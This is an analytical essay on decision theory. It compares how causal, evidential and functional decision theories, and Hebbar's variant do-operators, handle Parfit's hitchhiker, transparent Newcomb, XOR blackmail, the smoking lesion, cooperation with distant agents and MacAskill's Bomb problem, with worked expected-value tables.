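The calculation does clarify an older claim. According to *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an agent that follows Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory pays "even without the updateless feature", because it reasons that if its algorithm had output "refuse" in the city, it would have died in the desert. An updateless agent also pays, but for a different reason. It works out the best policy, which includes paying when it sees that it is in town, and follows that policy. The timeless agent's reasoning is sound only if its hypothetical can contradict what it observes.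 Under Hebbar's first definition, the same agent would conclude that it had been lucky.

### Inferring first, then intervening

Yudkowsky and Soares treat cutting and then conditioning as interchangeable with changing a node and its effects while holding everything else fixed. Taken literally, the second procedure matches neither of Hebbar's definitions, and it gives another way to let the agent's location change. The driver's skill or luck in judging the agent is not an effect of the agent's output. So if the agent has learned something about that skill or luck from being in town, it should apparently hold what it learned fixed and change only its own location.

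Pearl's theory has a procedure for this kind of reasoning, which he uses for questions about what would have happened in a particular case. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, names its three steps abduction, action and prediction:

1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the probabilities of any unobserved factors.
2. Action: set the variable in question to its new value, as the do-operator does.
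3. Prediction: compute the outcome in the altered model, using the updated probabilities.

The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses these steps to define a counterfactual. Besides a causal graph, the definition requires an equation for each variable and "noise" variables that represent the unobserved factors in those equations.

In Pearl's example, a fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, and two independent fair coins decide whether each is present. If someone intervenes to light a match, the chance of fire is 50%. But suppose we know there is no fire. That rules out one of the four equally likely combinations, and oxygen is present in only one of the other three, so the chance that lighting a match would have started a fire is 1/3. If the coins always landed the same way, the absence of fire would mean there was no oxygen, and this chance would be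 zero, although intervening without knowing whether there was a fire would still give a 50% chance of one.

Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, contrasts the two ways of using such evidence. In do-calculus conditioning, we first suppose the intervention and then consider only the cases where the observation holds. Hebbar's first definition does this by keeping only the refusers who got a ride. In counterfactual conditioning, we first update on the observation and then suppose the intervention, which may change the observed variable's value.

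Neither Pearl nor Hebbar applies the three steps to the hitchhiker, so the following derivation is new. Suppose that the driver has a 1% chance of misjudging the agent, whatever its output is. Before it reached the city, the agent gave probability *r* to its output being "pay". It is now in town, so either it pays and she judged it correctly, or it refuses and she misjudged it. The probability that she judged it correctly is

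c = 0.99r / (0.99r + 0.01(1 − r))

The agent holds *c* fixed and varies its output. If it pays, it is in town only if the driver was right, so paying is worth −$1,000c − $1,000,000(1 − c). If it refuses, it is in the desert if she was right, so refusing is worth −$1,000,000c.

| Earlier probability of paying (r) | Probability that the driver was right (c) | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
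|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |
| 50% | 99% | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | Pay |
| 0.1% | 9% | −$909,926 | −$90,164 | Refuse |
| 0% | 0% | −$1,000,000 | $0 | Refuse |

An agent therefore pays if its prior probability of paying was above about 1%, and otherwise refuses. In the last row, the agent is sure that it is a refuser, so it infers that the driver misread it. It holds her mistake fixed when it imagines being a payer, and concludes that she would have taken it for a refuser and left it to die.

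Expecting to pay and expecting to refuse are both self-confirming, but expecting to refuse is worse, because 99% of the agents that expect to refuse never reach the city. EDT's advice depends on the agent's beliefs about itself in much the same way.

The figures also depend on how one models the driver's mistakes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that two models can have the same graph and respond identically to every intervention, yet give different answers about counterfactuals. Suppose the driver would abandon 1% of agents if they were payers and rescue 1% of agents if they were refusers, and that membership in one group is independent of membership in the other. Payers still have a 99% chance of rescue and refusers a 1% chance. But an agent that is sure it refuses now learns nothing from its rescue about how the driver would have treated it as a payer. It values paying at −$10,990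 instead of −$1,000,000. It still refuses, since refusing costs nothing, but the dividing line falls from about 1% to about 0.01%. An agent would therefore have to know how the driver goes wrong, as well as how often, before it could decide.

Hebbar's second definition avoids this because the agent forgets before it does anything else. It has to give up both the belief that it is in town and whatever it concluded from being in town about variables that are not downstream of its output, such as the driver's luck. The driver's accuracy then goes back to 99%, and the agent's expectations about itself no longer matter.

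### A driver who never errs

With a perfect driver, refusers never reach the city. An agent that uses the first definition then has to condition on being in town and refusing, which has probability zero, so the expected utility of refusing is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares let an EDT agent ignore such options. If an agent with the first definition did the same, it would pay, because paying would be the only option left. But if the driver erred even once in a million cases, refusing would again have a value of $0, and the agent would refuse. It would be odd for a decision worth a million dollars to depend on such a small difference in the driver's accuracy.

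The second definition gives −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, which are very close to the figures for a driver who predicts almost perfectly. Inferring first and then intervening also gives these figures, unless the agent was certain beforehand that it would refuse. In that case, it has observed something it considered impossible, so the abduction step is undefined.

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* raises a further puzzle. A perfect driver is supposed to know what each agent would do in town, but being in town is contradictory for an agent that never pays. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one could prove both that such an agent would pay and that it would not.

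A small error rate removes the contradiction. Suppose the driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives everyone a ride if it is 1, and otherwise judges perfectly. Even if she draws 120, we can easily imagine that she had drawn 1 and picked up an agent that refuses to pay, and ask what that agent would have done. According to the post, however, this is not a general answer, because an agent might reasonably behave differently towards a perfect driver and a nearly perfect one.

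The post's own solution distinguishes an impossible situation from an impossible input. If the driver predicts perfectly, an agent that would refuse to pay cannot be in town. But a decision algorithm maps observations to acts, so one can ask what it would return given the observation "you are in town", even if it never receives that observation. For an agent that never pays, the answer is "refuse". A perfect driver can therefore predict what any agent would do in town, and a commitment to pay there is meaningful even for an agent that will never get there. An update to the post acknowledges that updateless decision theory was already doing something very similar, because it evaluates policies, which specify acts even for observations the agent could never make.

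### Selecting the node by observation

Yudkowsky and Soares build the same idea into FDT. In their 2017 formula, the agent never adds the observation to the model in which it compares its options, so there is no separate forgetting step. The model has an output variable for each observation the agent might make, such as one for what the algorithm returns when it sees the city. The agent intervenes on the variable that matches what it has seen.

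In the hitchhiker problem, an agent that sees the city must decide what its algorithm should return on seeing the city. The driver's judgement depends on this output variable, and the agent's location depends on her judgement. Setting the variable to "pay" gives a 99% chance of being in the city, and setting it to "refuse" gives 1%. The expected utilities are again −$10,990 and −$990,000. It makes no difference that the agent is already standing next to a cash machine, because the calculation doesn't use its current location.

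For the hitchhiker, selecting a node and forgetting downstream values are two ways to do the same calculation. In other problems they can give different results, because Yudkowsky and Soares's agent leaves every observation out of its model. The second definition on its own drops only what is downstream of the output, so it would keep the result of a coin toss. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy instead of a single output. The difference matters in some problems with several agents, but not in any they discuss in the paper.

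### The transparent Newcomb problem

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the device in detail for Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. Box A still holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave box A behind. She is right 99% of the time. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

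CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes because, with $1,000,000 in plain view, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing only $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people who consider the problem agree.

An FDT agent's graph has one variable for what its algorithm returns when it sees that box B is full and another for what it returns when it sees that box B is empty. The predictor's forecast depends only on the first variable. Her forecast determines what is in the box, and therefore what the agent sees and which variable determines its action. The agent has seen a full box, so it intervenes on the first variable. It also needs a probability, *q*, that it would take both boxes if it saw that box B was empty.

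If the algorithm returns "one-box" on a full box, the predictor forecasts this correctly and fills the box with probability 0.99, and the agent gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 she wrongly leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 if it then takes both boxes. If the algorithm returns "two-box" on a full box, she leaves the box empty with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01 she wrongly fills it, and the agent gets $1,001,000.

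- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01q × $1,000 = $990,000 + 0.01q × $1,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99q × $1,000 = $10,010 + 0.99q × $1,000

(The paper prints the constant in the second total as "$110,00".) One-boxing is worth at least $990,000 and two-boxing at most $11,000, whatever *q* is. So the agent leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see that box B is full.

The value of *q* should be 1. An agent that sees an empty box intervenes on the other variable, which doesn't affect the forecast or the chance that box B is full. Taking both boxes gains the agent $1,000 whenever box B is empty, so FDT recommends leaving box A only when the agent sees $1,000,000 in box B.

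Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for the quantity that the agent maximises here includes the condition OBS = full, meaning that the agent has observed a full box. Their figures do not follow from that formula. Conditioning on a full box would discard every case in which the box is empty, so one-boxing would be worth exactly $1,000,000, two-boxing would be worth $1,001,000, and FDT would recommend two-boxing. The condition is probably a slip, because their general definition of FDT does not include it and their verbal reasoning covers the cases with an empty box. The formula corresponds to Hebbar's first definition of the do-operator if the condition is kept, and to his second if it is removed.

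They also argue that one-boxing here is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver, and the payoffs do match after subtracting $1,001,000 from each one in the transparent Newcomb problem. Taking only a full box B becomes a loss of $1,000, taking both full boxes becomes $0, and finding box B empty and taking the $1,000 becomes a loss of $1,000,000. These are the payoffs for paying, refusing and dying. The expected utilities also match, since $990,010 and $11,000 become −$10,990 and −$990,000. The only difference is that an agent who finds box B empty still has a choice to make, unlike an agent left in the desert.

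Some philosophers nevertheless feel that one should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this comes from the framing. The hitchhiker story emphasises death in the desert, while the other emphasises money on a table, and refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved one's life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. That seems right, but it also weakens the hitchhiker problem as evidence for forgetting the observation. If paying seems rational because of gratitude, then the box problem may be a fairer test, and most people's intuition in that problem favours keeping the observation.

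Yudkowsky and Soares therefore rely on other arguments. One is that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to one-boxing if they knew about the problem in advance. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they argue, it is also rational to act as though one had. Some causal decision theorists deny this second step. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess accepts that a rational agent can plan one thing and then rationally do another, as did Joyce in conversation.

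Another argument is that an EDT agent would pay to wear a blindfold in front of the transparent boxes, although economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something at no cost. If the predictor knows that the agent won't be able to see into box B, the problem becomes the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which an EDT agent takes one box and expects $990,000. If the agent can see, it takes both boxes and expects only $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An FDT agent expects $990,000 with the blindfold and $990,010 without it, because in the 1% of cases where it finds box B empty, it can take the $1,000 instead.

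## Cutting incoming connections: blackmail and common causes

The hitchhiker problem and the transparent Newcomb problem can't show whether the logical do-operator should cut the arrows into the action node. Cutting them can matter only if something influences both the output and the payoff.

### Four operators

Hebbar treats cutting and forgetting as separate choices, which gives four operators. In all four, the agent's last step is to condition on the action node having the chosen value.

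| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Option 1: cut only | Option 2: cut and forget |
| Leave incoming arrows | Option 3: neither (EDT) | Option 4: forget only |

The top row contains the two definitions Hebbar compared in the hitchhiker problem. An agent that neither cuts nor forgets conditions on its choice, as an EDT agent does. The forget-only operator is new, and Hebbar describes it as a variant of EDT with "logicausal un-updating" ("logicausal" is his shorthand for causation among logical facts). After forgetting, an agent using this operator treats the output as evidence about everything else, including upstream facts.

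Only agents that use the operators in the right-hand column pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem without having committed to it earlier. Anyone who wants that result still has to decide whether to cut the incoming connections.

### Lesions and algorithms

The traditional argument for cutting comes from the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent can't tell whether it has the lesion, and it values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

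Gibbard and Harper observed that EDT and CDT can reuse their models of Newcomb's problem here, with smoking in place of two-boxing and cancer in place of an empty box. The EDT agent expects $990,000 if it refrains and $11,000 if it smokes, so it refrains. The CDT agent cuts the arrow from the lesion to its act and smokes. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent cannot consistently take one box and also smoke.

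Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because a predictor models the agent's algorithm and a lesion does not. They point out that a CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction, but would see no benefit in binding itself not to smoke before the cancer spreads. Their graph for an FDT agent contains two algorithms, one that enjoys smoking and one that mildly dislikes it. The lesion determines which of them controls the agent's body, and the agent doesn't know which one it is running. The lesion therefore has an arrow to the act but none to either algorithm's output, so its probability, *p*, stays the same whichever output the agent supposes. The algorithm that enjoys smoking calculates that smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, because it controls the body only if the agent has the lesion.

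Levinstein and Soares give a general reason for drawing the graph this way. FDT's output is a deterministic function of the agent's probabilities, utilities and graph, so once these inputs are fixed, no lesion can change it. A lesion can only affect which algorithm the agent runs, or whether its body does what the algorithm recommends.

Levinstein and Soares apply this to Joyce's murder lesion problem, in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a lesion that calms people's nerves but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A miss is worth −30, a hit is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0. Two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so conditioning on the act gives shooting a value of about −16.7. In the version they describe, some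 agents shoot or don't shoot automatically, and the rest follow FDT's advice whether or not they have the lesion. Among those who follow it, the chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that filling in the story differently could change the answer.

The choice of action node therefore does for an FDT agent much of what cutting does for a CDT agent. In both lesion problems, the output and the lesion are independent before the agent intervenes, so an agent that used these graphs but only conditioned on its output would also smoke in one and shoot in the other.

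The same is true of another problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it take the option it didn't choose, in which case it needs a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent that expects to take the $1 believes that it would take the $100 only if a ray had struck. It therefore associates the $100 with a net loss of $900, and takes the $1. But the ray acts on the agent's body, after the algorithm has produced its output. If the agent instead conditions on the algorithm outputting "take $100", it expects to receive $100 and almost certainly not need the check-up, provided it gives that output a nonzero probability.

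Unlike a lesion, some personal traits depend on how the agent decides. Levinstein and Soares also discuss a button that kills all psychopaths, which the agent is confident only a psychopath would press. On their preferred reading, being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various circumstances, which depends on one's algorithm. The trait is then downstream of the algorithm's output, and an FDT agent doesn't press the button because it would be a psychopath if it pressed.

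Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. The problem requires the agent to be unsure of its own desires, because an agent that noticed its craving for a cigarette would already have the evidence that smoking was supposed to provide. This is the basis of the "tickle defence" of EDT. And in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. An EDT agent therefore refrains only if it lives among people who decide differently from itself and doesn't know that they do.

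Hebbar takes no position on the problem. He is unsure whether an agent with reasonable beliefs could ever face it, and whether EDT is specified well enough to have an answer. That might depend on whether the agent knows its own algorithm, and on which part of the algorithm it identifies with.

### A common logical cause

Other logical facts can influence an algorithm's output. If an algorithm multiplies 17 by 23 while making its decision, the product influences what it returns, and might also influence something the agent cares about. Cutting the connection from such a fact to the output matters only if the agent is also uncertain about the fact, as it might be about a digit of π that nobody has computed.

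Suppose someone has promised the agent $1,000 if a particular distant digit of π is even. The agent can keep $10 or throw it away, and the choice affects nothing else. But its algorithm contains an old routine that uses the same digit. The agent understands this routine only roughly, and thinks its output is 80% likely to be "throw away" if the digit is even and 20% likely if it is odd. It thinks the digit is 50% likely to be even.

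An agent that leaves the incoming arrows in place treats throwing away the money as good news about the digit, because the chance that the digit is even is 80% given that output and 20% given "keep". An agent that cuts the arrow from the digit to its output leaves the chance at 50% for both outputs.

| | Leaving the arrow | Cutting the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Throw away $10 | 0.8 × $1,000 − $10 = $790 | 0.5 × $1,000 − $10 = $490 |
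| Keep $10 | 0.2 × $1,000 = $200 | 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 |

The agent hasn't observed anything downstream of its output, so forgetting makes no difference. The forget-only operator recommends throwing the money away, and the cut-and-forget operator recommends keeping it. This is the smoking lesion problem with a digit in place of the lesion. Unlike a lesion, the digit can be upstream of the output.

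However, the example needs an agent that doesn't fully understand itself. Suppose the agent knows that its algorithm follows the forget-only operator's recommendation and that the old routine no longer affects its output. The digit and the output then give it no evidence about each other. As long as the agent assigns some probability to each output, conditioning gives $490 for throwing the money away and $500 for keeping it, so it keeps the money. This is a logical counterpart of the tickle defence. The operators give different recommendations only if the digit still influences the output by a route that the agent's calculation does not reveal.

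### XOR blackmail

A problem known as XOR blackmail might seem to offer a better argument for cutting, because self-knowledge does not rescue EDT there. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent hears a rumour that termites have infested its house, which would cost it $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true:

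- There are no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and the agent will refuse on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) The agent receives the letter, and the predictor is never wrong. Should the agent pay?

An EDT agent that receives the letter pays. If the agent pays, the house is certainly free of termites and the agent loses only $1,000, whereas if it refuses, the house certainly has termites and it loses $1,000,000. The agent would still pay if the predictor had a small chance of error. For example, if the chance of termites was 10% before the letter arrived and the predictor is right about the agent 99% of the time, the agent's expected loss is about $2,100 if it pays and about $917,000 if it refuses.

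But paying can't get rid of termites. The agent's policy affects only when it receives the letter:

| Policy on receiving the letter | No termites (90%) | Termites (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter arrives, lose $1,000 | No letter, lose $1,000,000 |
| Refuse | No letter, lose nothing | Letter arrives, lose $1,000,000 |

Averaged over both columns, paying costs $100,900 and refusing costs $100,000. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where the problem first appeared as "Evidential Blackmail", gives an example with larger sums. A trading agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher demands $100 million on the same terms. An agent that pays will receive the demand 99.6% of the time. Its expected loss is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses.

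A defender of EDT can correctly point out that among agents who receive a letter, payers lose far less than refusers. Similarly, among hitchhikers who reach the city, refusers are $1,000 richer than payers. But in both problems, the agent's policy helps determine who is in the group being compared.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the tickle defence fails here, because an EDT agent pays even if it knows its own desires perfectly and knows that it will pay. It refuses only if it is so sure of refusing that it cannot condition on paying. The problem therefore isolates EDT's fault more cleanly than Newcomb's problem does. David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but they think Lewis's example, Newcomb's problem, does not establish the charge, since FDT and other rivals of EDT also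 recommend one-boxing.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay the blackmailer, but for different reasons. A CDT agent holds the letter and the termites fixed when it imagines acting differently. With termites, it would say that paying would have cost it another $1,000, even though the predictor would then have made a mistake. An FDT agent with termites would say that if it were the kind of agent that pays, the letter would never have arrived.

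Levinstein and Soares attribute EDT's mistake to a spurious correlation between paying and having no termites. Cutting incoming arrows does not remove this correlation, because no arrow runs into the output in an FDT agent's graph. Instead, arrows run to the letter from both the termites and the agent's output. The output and the termites are independent until the agent takes the letter into account, because the letter arrives only for certain combinations of the two. Similarly, if rain and a sprinkler were independent, someone who saw a wet pavement and learned that the sprinkler was off would infer that it had rained.

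The cut-only operator keeps the letter as evidence, so it recommends paying, as EDT does. The two operators that forget the letter, cut-and-forget and forget-only, return the chance of termites to 10%, whichever output the agent supposes. The expected loss is then $100,900 for paying and $100,000 for refusing, so both recommend refusing. Ordinary XOR blackmail is therefore a second argument for forgetting, but it gives no reason to prefer cut-and-forget to forget-only.

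### A proof instead of a letter

Hebbar says that forget-only and cut-and-forget lead to different choices in another version, which he calls logical XOR blackmail. Early in life, before it has thought about updatelessness, an agent finds a proof that "you will die soon XOR you will light $10 on fire", and also finds that burning the money is not upstream of dying. According to Hebbar, an agent using the forget-only operator burns the $10 and one using cut-and-forget does not.

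He doesn't draw a graph for this problem, and the following analysis is not his. A graph has to account for any correlation between its variables. In this problem, burning doesn't influence dying, so either dying influences burning, something else influences both, or the agent has observed something downstream of both.

Suppose burning and dying are otherwise unrelated, and the proved statement is a node with an arrow from each of them. The graph then has the same shape as the one for ordinary XOR blackmail, with the proof in place of the letter. The statement is downstream of burning, so both operators that forget drop it. If, before finding the proof, the agent thought it had a 1% chance of dying soon, and death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then burning the $10 is worth −$10,010 and keeping it is worth −$10,000. Forget-only therefore recommends keeping the money, contrary to what Hebbar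 says.

A good argument supports drawing the graph this way. A valid proof from true premises can exist only if its conclusion is true, and the truth of this conclusion depends partly on whether the agent burns the money. An agent that won't burn the money can therefore find such a proof only if it is going to die soon, while an agent that will burn the money can find one only if it isn't. Finding the proof selects among cases just as receiving the letter does.

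Suppose instead that the proof relies on a third fact. The agent might discover from its own source code that it will burn the $10 if a certain digit of π is odd, and that a machine will kill it if the same digit is even. The digit is upstream of both burning and dying, and the agent has observed nothing downstream of its output, so it has nothing to forget. Hebbar's verdicts are right in this case. Under forget-only, burning the money implies that the digit is odd and the agent will live, so burning is worth −$10 and keeping the money is worth −$1,000,000. Under cut-and-forget, the chance of death is the same either way, so the agent keeps its $10.

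His claim therefore holds if the proof works through something upstream, and fails if the agent should treat the proved statement as an observation. This is an example of the difficulty he raises about forgetting the value of a logical fact without forgetting how it relates to others. "Exactly one of these is true" could be either a value the agent has learned or a relationship it should keep.

*A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, a LessWrong post, raised this difficulty for theories of this kind in 2010. An agent following Yudkowsky's theory is supposed to treat its choice as determining every computation that is "dependent on" its own, and the post raises the question of what that phrase means. Being able to infer one result from the other can't be enough, because anyone who knows that exactly one of two statements is true can infer whether the second is true from whether the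 first is, however unrelated their subjects are.

Hebbar himself doubts that an agent could ever be in this position. In ordinary XOR blackmail, the agent believes the statement because a trustworthy predictor sent a letter. In his formulation, however, both EDT and FDT agents have to avoid updating on observations, for reasons to do with copies of the agent. Without such updates, he finds it hard to see how an agent could deduce the statement unless burning the money really did influence whether it died. Rejecting the problem is therefore the first of four responses he considers:

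- The agent need not have an answer, because the situation can't arise. (He adds that one might still want an answer, if judgements about what is correct shouldn't depend on whether a conceivable case turns out to be impossible.)
- It should burn the money, because doing so is evidence that it will live.
- It should not burn the money, because it would have wanted to commit to keeping it before it knew about the proof, even though it had not heard of updatelessness at the time.
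- It should not burn the money, because burning it does not cause it to live.

The digit example partly answers his doubt, since its proof needs neither a letter nor an arrow from burning to dying. But it raises the problem of self-knowledge again. An agent that knows it uses cut-and-forget also knows that it will keep the $10 whatever the digit is. So its source code can't make it burn the money when the digit is odd, and the story is inconsistent unless the agent misunderstands its own code or its calculation doesn't control its actions. A defender of forget-only could fairly say that the case is too strange to be strong evidence.

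### Cooperation with distant agents

The other disagreement Hebbar mentions concerns evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). A large enough universe probably contains many agents that reason somewhat as we do but are too far away for us to affect or hear from. We may still care what they do, and they may care what we do. ECL is the idea that we should give some weight to their values when we act, because doing so is evidence that they are giving some weight to ours. It is in effect a twin prisoner's dilemma with many players, most of whom are only roughly alike.

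MacDermott and colleagues ask whether an act should change how I view others who are similar to me. Exact copies pose no difficulty for FDT, because it cuts the arrows into the agent's output but keeps the arrows from that output to the copies' acts. Agents who are only roughly similar are harder to handle. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, and that nobody has a complete one.

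Hebbar says only that forget-only "seems more likely to have ECL-like behavior". A plausible reason is that rough similarity between agents often comes from a common upstream cause. Two agents on different planets might run different algorithms that both assess the same argument for cooperating. Whether the argument is sound is a logical fact that influences both outputs, but neither output influences the other.

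Suppose each agent cooperates with probability 90% if the argument is sound and 10% if it isn't, independently of the other, and each thinks it 50% likely to be sound. Conditional on one agent cooperating, the other cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Conditional on one defecting, the other cooperates with probability 18%. Using the payoffs from the twin prisoner's dilemma:

| | Forget only | Cut and forget |
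|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other cooperates if the agent does | 82% | 50% |
| Chance that the other cooperates if the agent defects | 18% | 50% |
| Value of cooperating | $820,000 | $500,000 |
| Value of defecting | $181,000 | $501,000 |

The agent cooperates under forget-only, but under cut-and-forget it severs the link to the argument and defects, as a CDT agent does against its twin.

This graph has the same structure as the one with the digit of π, so someone who thinks it absurd to throw away $10 for good news about a digit, but sensible to cooperate with distant agents, can't justify both judgements by choosing whether to cut. They might instead say that the graph for distant agents is wrong. If both agents decide by computing the same function, its output should be the action node, with arrows to both acts, and then even a cut-and-forget agent will cooperate. It is unclear how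 far this extends to agents that share only part of their reasoning.

ECL matters to Hebbar partly because it is more relevant to humans than the twin prisoner's dilemma, and partly because we are "born into it", so no earlier commitment could take its place. But he considers CDT's failure to recommend ECL a weaker objection to CDT than its defection against a twin, because the ECL objection has force only for people who find ECL appealing in itself. He does, but can imagine rejecting it on reflection.

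### Whether to cut

The table below lists what each operator recommends when the agent's action node is its output, using the graphs described above.

| Problem | Cut only | Cut and forget | Neither | Forget only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Logical XOR blackmail, proof downstream | Burn $10 | Keep $10 | Burn $10 | Keep $10 |
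| Logical XOR blackmail, shared upstream fact | Keep $10 | Keep $10 | Burn $10 | Burn $10 |
| Digit of π | Keep $10 | Keep $10 | Throw away $10 | Throw away $10 |
| Distant agents, shared argument upstream | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The verdict depends only on forgetting in the first three problems and only on cutting in the last three. The smoking lesion is not included because an agent using Yudkowsky and Soares's graph smokes under every operator, and an EDT agent refrains only if it conditions on the act instead of the output.

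One reason to cut incoming connections is that an agent shouldn't give something up to get good news about things it does not influence. Cutting also lets an agent evaluate an output it is certain it won't choose, whereas forget-only has the same problem as EDT with options of probability zero.

Besides ECL, a reason to leave the arrows in place is that the agent then depends less on having drawn them correctly. Suppose an agent in the opaque Newcomb problem mistakenly attributes the match between its output and the forecast to some upstream logical fact. It would take both boxes under cut-and-forget but still take one under forget-only, because it has observed nothing that it needs to forget and the correlation is the same whichever way the arrows run. Such errors can still mislead a forget-only agent, since it has to know which of its observations are downstream.

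Hebbar is unsure which of the two operators is better, and very uncertain whether his own intuitions are evidential or logicausal. He wants a decision theory to give the right answer "for the right reason". A commenter replied that this is hard to reconcile with choosing a theory by whether one likes its verdicts, and that it would be better to ask what it means for a decision to have good consequences. Hebbar includes cutting in his best guess at the full operator, but adds in a footnote that readers who prefer forget-only can leave it out.

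## Objections to disregarding what one has seen

Under both cut-and-forget and forget-only, the agent sets aside something it knows to be true. Critics of FDT think this is where the theory goes most badly wrong. Their case against paying the driver rests on three premises:

1. The agent is in town and knows it.
2. It would still be in town if it refused to pay, and it would be $1,000 richer than if it paid.
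3. An agent that knows what each of its options would bring should choose the one that would bring the most.

If all three premises are true, the agent should refuse. The same reasoning favours taking both boxes when box B is visibly full. Anyone who wants the do-operator to disregard what the agent has seen must reject at least one premise, and defenders of FDT disagree about which.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the agent is in town but deny that it would still be there if it refused. They hold that an agent should consider that it might have seen something different if it had acted differently. They add that a CDT agent's hypotheticals are no more realistic, because they involve a reliable predictor failing exactly when the agent makes its choice.

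Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's "Functional Decision Theory" for a journal that rejected it, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that they misread ordinary conditionals. Suppose an agent facing two transparent boxes sees that the one that might have held $1,000,000 is empty. On the ordinary reading, if the agent took only that box, it would get an empty box. Schwarz allows that when a predictor is very reliable, the conditional can also be read as "backtracking", which means reasoning from the supposed act to what must have come before it, but he holds that the ordinary reading is still available.

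Schwarz also finds it odd that FDT values refusing a blackmailer mostly because of scenarios in which the agent refuses nothing. Blackmailers avoid agents that refuse, so nearly all of the value of refusing comes from scenarios in which nobody makes a threat. But those scenarios can't be what would happen if the agent refused, since it would then, trivially, be refusing. Schwarz therefore advises defenders of FDT to drop claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act, and to suppose only that FDT outputs that act for the problem at hand.

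Hebbar's operator already works this way, since its action node is the algorithm's output. But someone who takes Schwarz's advice can no longer deny that the agent would still be in town if it refused. They in effect reject the third premise, and have to explain why an agent should choose between two acts by supposing something other than that it performs each one.

### Bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, calls a version of that premise Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of its circumstances and of each act's payoff should take the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect it, and he offers a problem called Bomb to show what happens when one doesn't.

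An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it will burn the agent slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box it would take, and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. The agent is happy, is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so its choice can't affect its reputation or any later prediction.

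CDT and EDT agents take Right. An FDT agent's graph has an arrow from its output on seeing a bomb to the forecast, and arrows from the forecast to the bomb and the note. The bomb and the note are both downstream of the output, so Hebbar's operator forgets them. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem, the expected values are:

| Output on seeing a bomb | Keeping the observation | Forgetting it |
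|---|---|---|
| Left | −$1,000,000 | −$10⁻¹⁸ |
| Right | −$100 | about −$100 |

After forgetting, the agent assigns a probability of only 10⁻²⁴ to there being a bomb if it outputs "Left", so it takes Left and burns to death. It would take Right only if it valued avoiding this death at more than about $10²⁶.

The hitchhiker who uses the operator pays $1,000 and survives, but an agent that uses it in Bomb dies to save $100. MacAskill considers this verdict much less plausible than the worst verdicts of CDT or EDT. He also anticipates the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of anything. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as its evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty.

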